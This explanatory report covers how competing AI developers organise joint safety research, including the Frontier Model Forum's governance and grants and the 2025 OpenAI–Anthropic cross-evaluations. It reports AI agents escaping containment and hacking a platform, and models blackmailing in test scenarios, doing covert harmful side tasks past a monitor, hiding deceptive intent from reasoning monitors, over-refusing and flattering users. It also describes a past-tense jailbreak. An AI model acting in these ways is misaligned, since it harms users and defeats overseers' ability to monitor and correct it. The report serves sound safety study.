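# How competing AI companies can organise joint safety research: leadership, membership and decision-making

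## What a joint safety research body is and why rival AI companies might form one

In a joint safety research body, or consortium, two or more AI developers fund, carry out or share safety research under agreed rules. Other organisations may also take part. Safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing harm. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, finding out why they misbehave, and building controls that still work when they do. The most relevant companies are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, and each does most of its safety research in-house.

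Events in 2026 made joint safety work more pressing. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a London law firm's summary of September's news, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken out of the closed environments meant to contain them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on frontier developers to slow down and coordinate on safety standards, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed his call. That debate was mostly about speed and standards. Pooling research is a separate proposal, which a company can support or oppose regardless of its position in that debate.

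### How it differs from a standards body, a regulator and a lobby

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties agree on a goal and pursue it in parallel, from collaboration, in which they pursue it jointly. The paper is about states, but the terms also fit companies. The AI accord between the Trump administration and six technology companies is an example of coordination. Each company is to set up its own safety-monitoring team and bring in an outside auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A joint research body requires collaboration, because its members contribute money, people, computing power or findings to produce something that more than one of them can use.

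A standards body writes the tests and rules that others use to judge whether a system is safe enough, and may do no research itself. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported a hoped-for launch in late 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of that story, listed the planned functions: support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, a way to hold companies to their earlier voluntary promises, and accreditation of auditors. None of these functions is research, although the planners were still debating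 whether the body should run tests itself.

A regulator has legal powers. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate safety duties for frontier developers and propose a new regulator to enforce them with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A trade lobby presses its members' interests on governments. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside one company. OpenAI has agreed to give four such organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's rivals can learn from the assessors' findings only if somebody publishes them.

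Real bodies mix these roles. The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how INPO conducts research, inspects plants, collects best practices and gives operators report cards. It has no legal power over operators and relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once brought about the removal of a plant owner's two top executives by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that the large AI developers support, also combines research funding with joint communication on policy. The share of a body's money and staff time that goes into research is therefore a better guide to its role than its name.

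### What companies can do together

The fullest classification, in Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), lists seven forms of direct work between frontier developers. Two of them, agreeing to pause development at a danger threshold and setting technical standards, guide or restrain companies without producing findings. The other five are joint testing, sharing information about incidents, sharing methods, pooling computing power, and building models together. These can be grouped into four activities, since joint testing and sharing methods usually occur together.

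- Companies can share incidents, including near misses. Say an agent at one company escapes through a flaw in the software that seals off its test environment. The company tells the others how, and they close the same gap before their own agents find it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a voluntary information-sharing agreement since March 2025, though Felstead found very few public details of how it works.
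- They can share methods and evaluations. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models. Felstead points out the limit of the exercise: it covered only models already on public release, so it could not catch a fault before customers met it.
- They can pool computing power. Felstead cites no real case, so take an invented one: a small developer has every chip tied up in product work, and a larger member lends it a week on a data centre to run safety tests it would otherwise skip.
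- They can build models for safety testing. Here too the example has to be invented. Several companies train one model with a deliberate hidden fault, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain word appears in the request, and each then tries its detection tools on it. They can compare results directly, and nobody has to hand over a commercial model.

Felstead restated the list for a general audience in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), without joint model building. The activities with a public record are also those that require the least from members. Testing a rival's released model takes staff time and reveals little that a paying customer could not discover, whereas lending chips gives a competitor a scarce resource.

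### Why each company alone does too little

Much of the harm from AI falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as one reason companies may invest too little in reducing that harm. Its example is non-consensual intimate imagery, which harms the victim at no expense to the developer.

Companies also have less incentive to fund safety research because they pay for it upfront, while the resulting knowledge spreads to competitors. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, expects a shortfall in exploratory research, whose results may be years away, and in work on rare catastrophes, which wins few customers. He does not expect one in all safety research, since developers have spent heavily on refining reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers people rate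 highly. His evidence for the shortfall is indirect and weaker than his argument from incentives. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% said that safety research should have more or much more priority, and OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to study the control of future superhuman systems. However, the survey did not measure spending, and OpenAI's reorganisation may have had several causes.

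Joint funding could lead companies to develop safety methods that none would develop alone. For example, a method might cost 10 to develop and be worth 4 to each of five companies, or 20 in total. A company that developed it alone would pay 10 for a benefit of 4 and lose 6, so none would. If the five split the cost equally, each would pay 2 for a benefit of 4 and gain 2.

### What breaks the bargain

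Suppose one company refuses to pay, leaving the other four to split the bill, but gets the method anyway because they publish it or because staff who know it change jobs. Gaining from research without contributing to it is called free riding.

| Companies that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | none left |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 4 |
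| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.00 | −1.00 | 4, if the project went ahead |

A company does better by refusing to pay if the others continue, and the others have reason to continue as long as at least three companies pay. If only two were left, each would pay 5 for a benefit of 4, so the project would end. Free riding therefore need not prevent the research, because three companies may pay while two benefit without paying. But every company would prefer to be one of those two, and while they all wait for others to volunteer, nobody develops the method.

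The companies could try to fix this by each promising to pay its 2 only if all five pay. A company that refused would then get nothing, so paying would be its better choice. But the promise is hard to believe, because if one company refused, the other four would still gain 1.5 each by going ahead, and the refuser knows this.

Withholding the method from companies that have not paid would be a more effective threat, but it would somewhat reduce safety. Trout recounts that after Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators came to see themselves as "hostages of each other", because an accident at one plant damaged the whole industry. No AI accident on that scale has yet shown whether AI companies are in the same position. If they are, paying members have good reason to share the method with a company that paid nothing.

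Two other remedies involve the government. Trout would have the government require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a jointly owned insurer that would pay for safety research. This would amount to compulsory membership of a joint research venture. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) instead proposes matching funds under a rule known as quadratic finance, which sets a project's total budget at the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. In the example, five contributions of 0.4 produce a budget of 10, of which the public pays 8. If one company drops out, the remaining four contributions produce only 6.4. A company that refuses to contribute therefore saves 0.4 instead of 2, and risks losing a benefit of 4. Taxpayers, or whoever pays the insurance fees behind the scheme, carry most of the cost.

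The bargain can also fail when everyone is willing to pay, because some safety methods also make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as an example. If keeping the method secret would give a company a commercial lead worth 9, developing it alone would yield 3 (4 plus 9 minus 10), which is more than the 2 it would get from sharing. Its four rivals would then go without the method. A market leader may stay out for a different reason, which is that sharing would help the others catch up. If losing its lead would set it back by 3, its gain of 2 from sharing would become a loss of 1.

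One answer is to choose topics with little commercial value. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points to safety advances that give hardly any competitive edge, and compares them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. For rival states, Bucknall and colleagues favour research on shared protocols and ways of verifying what an AI developer is doing. A body that keeps to such topics will have fewer disputes, but it will also exclude methods that make a model both safer and better, which may include some of the most useful ones.

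The arrangement can still fail if the companies value the research differently. Suppose the method is worth 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1 to the five companies, which still totals 20. An equal charge of 2 would leave the last company 1 worse off, so it would refuse. Charging each company half of what the method is worth to it (4, 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5) would cover the cost and leave all five better off, but only the company knows that value, and it can pay less by understating it. Real companies seem to differ this much. According to Fladgate, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta believes that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, and a company run on that belief will presumably value joint safety research less than Anthropic would.

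In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, named five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Four correspond to numbers in the example. The shared gain should be large (the 2 that each company earns), and the extra reward for not paying should be small (here it is another 2, which is a lot). A company that pays when the others do not should lose little, and all should lose heavily if nobody pays. The fifth condition is trust that the others will keep their word. The paper covers responsible development in general, of which joint research is one part. It assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first to market, but concedes that late entrants often do better. If that holds in AI, the pressure to skimp on safety is weaker than the example suggests.

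### Three design questions and five answers

The rules of a joint body can change these numbers. The dispute over how to organise one is about who leads it, who is admitted, and how the members decide.

Someone has to lead the body and choose which methods to develop. A leader on loan from one member may favour what suits that member, while an outsider may lack the knowledge or access to choose well. Admitting more companies reduces each one's share of the cost, so ten companies would pay only 1 each towards a cost of 10, but it also leads to more leaks and disagreement. Exclusion also has critics. 李 reports fears that the planned standards authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers who release their models openly. The voting rule matters too. Suppose the five companies that value the method at 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1 vote on whether to fund it at an equal charge of 2 each.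 Three would vote for the project, one would be indifferent and one would vote against. Under majority rule, the project would go ahead and the company that voted against would pay 2 for research it values at 1. Under unanimity, that company could block a project worth twice its cost.

There are four views on how to organise joint safety research, each with different answers to these questions. Some people want the member companies that fund the body to run it through a board of their representatives, because those companies hold the models and the money. Others prefer separate joint projects, each with its own partners and agreement, like the OpenAI–Anthropic tests, and see no need for a standing organisation. Those who distrust the companies' judgement of their own products want outside leadership from independent directors, scientists or a public authority. The most ambitious proposal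 is a single shared laboratory with its own staff and computing power.

Sceptics hold that rival companies should not pool their work at all. Two objections to coordination on pace and standards could support that view. Zuckerberg is confident in existing incentives. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law, warned that AI companies seeking exemptions from that law while lobbying for new regulation could look like "moat digging". These objections apply to pooled research only if companies would pay for enough of it unprompted, or if the leading developers could use a joint body to hold back everyone else.

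## The case for a body run by its member companies

The companies that would pay for a joint body also hold most of what its researchers would need. They have the unreleased models, the engineers who trained them, and the logs of what users and agents did with them. An outside leader would have to ask for each of these, and might not know which logs exist. Company representatives on a board are more likely to know, and they can assign their own colleagues to a problem without first negotiating access.

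A body run by its member companies may also start sooner, because the companies already have working relationships. Chris Meserole told a US House subcommittee that strengthening existing information-sharing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He has an interest in that conclusion, since he directs the Frontier Model Forum, which runs one of those channels.

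Supporters also expect companies to speak more freely in private. Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, that makes its model write working malware. Publishing it would help criminals. Telling a government agency is safer, but the report might not stay private, and Meserole asked for clearer rules on when agencies may have to disclose what companies volunteer. If the developer instead tells a few rivals in confidence, they can check whether the same prompt works on their own models.

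A further argument is that research protects people only if developers use it. Companies are more likely to run safety tests they helped choose and to keep paying for a body whose priorities they set.

### How the Frontier Model Forum works

The Frontier Model Forum is the clearest working example of member control. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business associations rather than charities. Such associations may lobby, but the Forum says it does not. It does answer government consultations, and its members would welcome Meserole's request to Congress for clearer guidance on competition law.

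An executive director leads the Frontier Model Forum, and an operating board of company representatives oversees him. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six directors, one from each member.

| Member | Director | Post at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
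| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

The Forum's first tax return, republished by the website Siviq, shows that the member companies control the board. Each voting member appoints one director. In the year to June 2024, four of the five voting directors came from the companies, and each gave the Forum an average of one hour a week. The fifth, Meserole, worked full-time. The return lists four of the five as "independent", but on a US tax return that mainly means a director has no financial tie to the non-profit itself. Those four were almost certainly the company representatives, not Meserole, the only director from outside the companies.

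In October 2023 the companies chose Meserole, who had run an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. They also promised an advisory board with "a range of perspectives and expertise" to help guide the Forum's strategy, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The annual report does not mention such a board.

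Little seems to have changed in 2026. Meserole gave Congress the same list of six members in June, and he was still executive director in September. In November, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* included statements from Larter, Crampton and Baker on behalf of their companies. Anthropic's statement came from its head of public affairs instead of Sellitto, and Meta supplied none. This is not enough evidence to conclude that either company has replaced its director or lost interest.

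To join, a company has to meet three criteria, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page spells out:

- It must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- It must have a track record of safety. This means publicly acknowledging the risks of frontier models, publishing guidelines for managing them, supporting outside research, and having a review process that can delay or suspend a release.
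- It must intend to contribute, by taking part in the Forum's activities and funding it for at least three years.

For the first criterion, the Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum may judge this by ordinary benchmarks or by tests for dangerous abilities. If the best model in wide use for a year scores 60 on a benchmark and the best new model scores 80, a developer whose model scores 61 still meets the criterion. The Forum chose a definition that includes models below the state of the art so that more companies could contribute.

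The Frontier Model Forum's annual report lists four workstreams: biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI models themselves, and frontier AI frameworks, in which a developer states which precautions it would take at which level of danger. By June 2026 the menu on the Forum's *Updates* page also listed nuclear risks. The biology group includes experts from inside and outside the member companies. Its discussions informed a paper on which results of biological safety tests developers should publish, show only to trusted experts, or keep private.

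Most of the Forum's own output is guidance of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026. The jailbreak scheme, which followed in November, rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. With a common scale, companies can fix the worst flaws first and compare their findings. Security experts from several companies worked on the scheme, which shows the practical value of membership. Anthropic had earlier drafted its own severity scale with partners in a cybersecurity project, so such work could start without a standing body. But five of the six members publicly backed the Forum's version. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

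### What the members' money has paid for

Member fees fund the Forum, which had operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Neither the annual report nor the tax return gives the fee per company, but a flat fee of $500,000 would fit both figures if the four founders paid in the first year and all six members in the second.

In its first year the Forum spent $1.03 million, only about half of its income. About $402,000 went on pay and $202,000, a fifth of the total, on lawyers. It made no grants from its own account. The share of spending that went on programmes, which include the briefs and working groups as well as research, rose from 55% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. If the Forum spent all of its 2025 revenue, programme spending that year would be about $1.8 million.

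The main research money is held separately, in the AI Safety Fund. The four founding companies created it in October 2023 with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (later through Schmidt Sciences) and Jaan Tallinn. The original commitment was over $10 million. The annual report now lists the total as $12 million but does not show how much came from the companies.

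The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the organisers approached these recipients directly and paid only for research on models already in use. Like the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models, such research cannot catch a fault before a model is released.

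In its second round, in November 2025, the AI Safety Fund gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the projects. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, is building monitors that use only an AI agent's visible behaviour to detect scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues aims of its own. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. The University of Toronto is studying how sanctions could regulate groups of interacting AI systems.

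Two earlier grants have led to finished tests, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* described in June 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions, with photographs and microscope images, on practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. A model that answers them well could help someone get past a failed experiment. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, organised by the steps an attacker would have to take. According to its annual report, the Forum was still withholding that dataset and the related papers until reviewers had checked whether they would help attackers.

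The Forum also funded a laboratory trial outside the two grant rounds, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. In the trial, novices try to complete a multi-step biological procedure, some with help from an AI model and the rest with only the internet. A difference in success rates would show how much the model adds to what a determined novice can already find online. Such trials suit joint funding because they are expensive and their results are relevant to every developer's release decisions.

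The two finished tests also involve free riding on a small scale. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum after the fund began and are not among the fund's listed supporters, but their safety teams can use the virology test, as can those of companies outside the Forum. The founders paid anyway. The sums were small for them, and philanthropists paid part of the cost.

### How the fund moved closer to the companies

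The Meridian Institute, a non-profit separate from the companies, administered the fund at first, with help from an advisory committee of outside experts, company experts and people with experience of making grants. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page said that Meridian Prime administered the fund "independently". In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund.

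The move removed the only organisation between the companies and the grant money, although they did not have to push Meridian aside to get this result. The people who manage the fund now report to a board of representatives from companies whose models the grantees may study. The last call for proposals closed in January 2025, when Meridian was still in charge, and the Forum made the awards ten months later. In its announcement, the Forum mentioned a "rigorous review process" but did not name the reviewers or say whether Meridian's committee had any part in the choice.

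The Forum says it will spend the rest of the fund on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks. The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, which left at most $2.8 million of the $12 million, before any running costs. Funding narrow projects gives the Forum's staff more influence over topics than an open call would, because they decide what counts as a bottleneck.

### The 2025 information-sharing agreement

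In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share safety information in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page gives its three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data used to train a model.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can tell each other who the attackers may be and what methods they use.
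- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyber-attacks, or acting without human control.

All six members take part. The Forum provides the secure channel and rules meant to protect trade secrets and keep the exchanges within competition law. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum has not published its text, so outsiders cannot tell whether members are penalised for taking information without sharing any.

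The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company informs an authority within a set time after something goes wrong, and from incident response, which means containing the damage. A member could therefore warn its five rivals without any regulator hearing of it.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in the areas the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A collection of jailbreaks is useful because each company can test its own models against every attack in it. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which may come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum says the sharing supported members' efforts to make their models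 safer, but readers have only its word for this because the update does not give the number of items shared, who shared them, or which flaws members fixed as a result.

An example with more outside evidence came in April 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Distillation means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one, and it is adversarial when a developer does it on a large scale against the owner's terms. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. The companies hope to spot the copying more reliably and work out who is behind it by comparing what they see.

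This shows that fierce competitors will use the channel, but it is an easy case because they have a financial reason to share. The same article cites an estimate by US officials that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley's AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. Sharing also serves safety, because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, as Meserole told Congress. Sharing is harder when the information embarrasses the company that discloses it, and there is little public evidence of whether companies do it. The agreement covers model autonomy, but the companies have not said whether they used the Forum to warn each other about the agent escapes of 2026.

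The Forum was also not especially quick to set the channel up. In October 2023 its members said they were already developing a process for sharing vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, but the first six companies signed the agreement 17 months later. The delay may reflect the legal difficulty of the task more than any reluctance, and later exchanges can build on the rules now in place. But speed is one of the main arguments for member control, and this delay weakens it.

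### Objections to member control

Critics can first point out that the Forum took in $3 million in a year, while AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure. Its defenders can reply that the accounts leave out the time of the members' own experts, who do much of the work, and that exchanging warnings takes little money. This is a fair defence of the briefs and the information sharing, but not of the research. The fund's 23 grants averaged about $400,000, which any one member could have paid alone. The Forum has not yet tried, on a large scale, to develop methods too expensive for one company to justify. It has instead produced shared tests, which are useful because several developers can use the same ones.

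Another concern is that four of the six directors work in policy or global affairs, and none has a title that suggests running a research team. Such directors may favour work that helps their companies in debates over regulation, and may struggle to judge which technical projects are promising. However, the board does not have to do the research itself. Policy staff can win agreement inside their companies, and the Forum's working groups bring in specialists. This arrangement suits a body that mostly writes guidance, but it would suit a large research programme less well because the directors would have to choose between competing technical proposals.

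The most serious objection is that the members oversee the funding of research on themselves. The grants so far do not look like an attempt to avoid bad news, since they fund work on deceptive models and on how AI could help people carry out biological attacks, which could well embarrass the companies. In the laboratory trial, independent experts in biosafety and national security review the results, and their review determines whether and when the results are published. There is no public sign that a member has blocked a grant or suppressed a result.

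Funders can also influence research through their choice of topics. Judging by their titles, the second-round projects concern the behaviour and misuse of AI systems, or defences against them, and none concerns the conduct of the companies, such as whether they keep their promises to test models before release. Grantees who hope for another award also have a reason not to offend the people who manage the fund. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, which built the two biological tests, both received money again in the second round. Good earlier work would explain these repeat awards, but they also show that some evaluators have come to rely on the fund.

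When member companies discuss safety in private, outsiders learn less. Meserole told Congress that he joined the Forum because he wanted trusted channels to carry information about AI's abilities and risks from the industry to the public and policymakers. He also testified that recent advances in AI's hacking abilities had followed a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody, but that policymakers' awareness of the trend was fairly low. The Forum cannot make officials read its briefs, but if its members could see the trend and the government could not, the members were learning more from each other than the public was learning from them.

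The Forum has said it will test sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and will set up more channels with governments where needed. Three of its founders are also planning a separate standards body, which The Information calls the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

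## The case for separate joint projects without a standing body

Two companies that want to answer one question do not need a board or membership rules. They can agree on terms for a single project and end the arrangement when it finishes. Suppose two developers want to know whether a monitor built for one company's agents can catch misbehaviour by the other's. They have to agree which models each will give the other access to, how long the work will take, who may read the results, and when to publish them. If the project goes well, they can plan a harder one or invite a third company.

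Starting small avoids some difficulties of a larger body. With only two partners, each can see whether the other is doing its share, and neither can be outvoted. A company can also find out, with little at risk, whether a rival keeps its word before trusting it with anything valuable. Felstead argues that direct relationships allow binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise, while a convening body such as the Frontier Model Forum is useful for broad principles and some information sharing. He sees the two as complementary. He also expects companies that work together to become invested in each other's safety, which would give each a reason to keep its own standards high.

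### The 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-documented project of this kind took place in June and early July 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and each published a report on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes OpenAI's.

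Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's public API, which lets outside programmers send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the external safety filters on its own models that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, not ChatGPT or the Claude app, where extra filters might stop some of the same behaviour.

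Anthropic's main tool was an auditing agent, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Starting from 250 prompts, it simulated users and invented situations for the model under test. Another Claude model scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, usually without seeing which model it was judging.

When their instructions encouraged cooperation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. A simple direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 sometimes helped too but resisted more, and o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious still. o3 wrongly refused requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially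 likely to encourage simulated users who seemed delusional.

Anthropic also ran three other tests:

- Invented scenarios gave models a chance to blackmail someone. o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so the figures are not comparable with those for the others.
- Models had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the second. The Claude models succeeded much more often. Anthropic put most of the difference down to general ability at using tools, which its own software limited by discarding the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns.
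- A second auditing agent investigated each model 50 times without prepared scenarios. Here o3 did no better than the Claude models, although it had done well in many of the other tests.

OpenAI's tests covered four areas.

| Area | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Users try to make a model break its operator's rules or reveal a secret | Both Claude models and o3 protected a password every time; the Claude models did best when a user's request conflicted with the operator's rules |
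| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Factual questions without web access | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 tasks, each run 100 times, that tempt an agent to lie or cheat | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; o4-mini, and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on, did less well |

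The most effective jailbreak against the Claude models was to put a harmful request in the past tense, asking which tactics people once used instead of which work now. But when OpenAI's staff read the answers by hand, they concluded that the automatic grader's errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models.

OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings largely matched problems it was already working on, including misuse and sycophancy. It also valued the less familiar tests, such as those for whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic said that it had learned about limitations in its own models and ways to improve its tests. By OpenAI's account, the findings confirmed known problems more than they revealed new ones. That is still useful, because a company has reason to doubt good results from tests it designed and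 marked itself.

Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. Anthropic ran most of its tests in software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI had designed almost all of its scheming tasks to trip up its own smaller models, so those tasks could easily miss weaknesses specific to Claude.

The companies also disagreed about the effort involved. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and wanted more standard software for the next round. Anthropic said the exercise took substantial logistical work and expected such projects to remain a small part of its testing. It thought publishing test materials would reach more developers. This challenges the case for joint projects, because a rival can run a published test on its own unreleased models without any agreement, although it would then be back to evaluating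 itself.

### The unfinished second round

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed testing each other's models again. Their lawyers had worked on a legally binding agreement earlier in the year, according to SBS's Korean report, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would have promised to keep none of the other's data. The draft excluded unreleased models, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese report, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. If these accounts are right, the first exercise had built enough trust for the companies to negotiate a contract, but not enough for them to give each other access to models before release.

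Reports disagree about what happened next. SBS cited a source who did not know whether the companies had finalised the deal before July, when OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Both companies declined to comment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, and Fladgate wrote that negotiations were continuing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but his source was a podcast's summary of other reporting.

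There is no public sign that the two companies have completed a second round or that a third company has joined them. But in September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). That work might not include testing each other's models.

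Gray Swan, an outside firm, has been testing many companies' models as they come out. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks by November 2026. One benchmark measures how likely a single jailbreak attempt is to get past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI and Anthropic had avoided precise comparisons of this kind in 2025. For released models, a specialist firm can do much of what rivals would do for each other. A joint project adds most when it gives testers something an outsider lacks, such as relaxed filters or early access.

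### Papers by staff of several companies

Researchers can also write a paper together, which requires even less of their employers. In 2025 staff at several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published a position paper on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to OpenAI's summary, the researchers see monitoring this reasoning as a fragile but effective way to understand possible scheming.

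In OpenAI's tests that summer, when o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote that explicitly, and a monitor could have caught it. But Opus 4 often seemed to avoid words associated with deception even while it was deceiving someone, so a monitor looking for stated bad intentions could easily miss the deception.

A joint paper can show policymakers that experts at rival companies agree, and it gives staff an argument to use with their own managers. It cannot commit the companies, because the researchers who sign it do not sign on behalf of their employers. If a company found a cheaper way to train models that made their reasoning unreadable, the paper would not prevent the company from using it. A paper also does not give researchers access to the private reasoning of another company's models. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI could publish extracts from Claude's reasoning, but Bowman and colleagues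 could not use any test that depended on reading a model's private reasoning.

Geoffrey Hinton, outside research fellows, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote a 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that two of the co-authors, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, said companies had in many cases not put internal safeguards in place. Writing with company staff evidently did not stop them from criticising the industry. But their criticism also shows that a company's practices can fall far short of what its own researchers publicly endorse.

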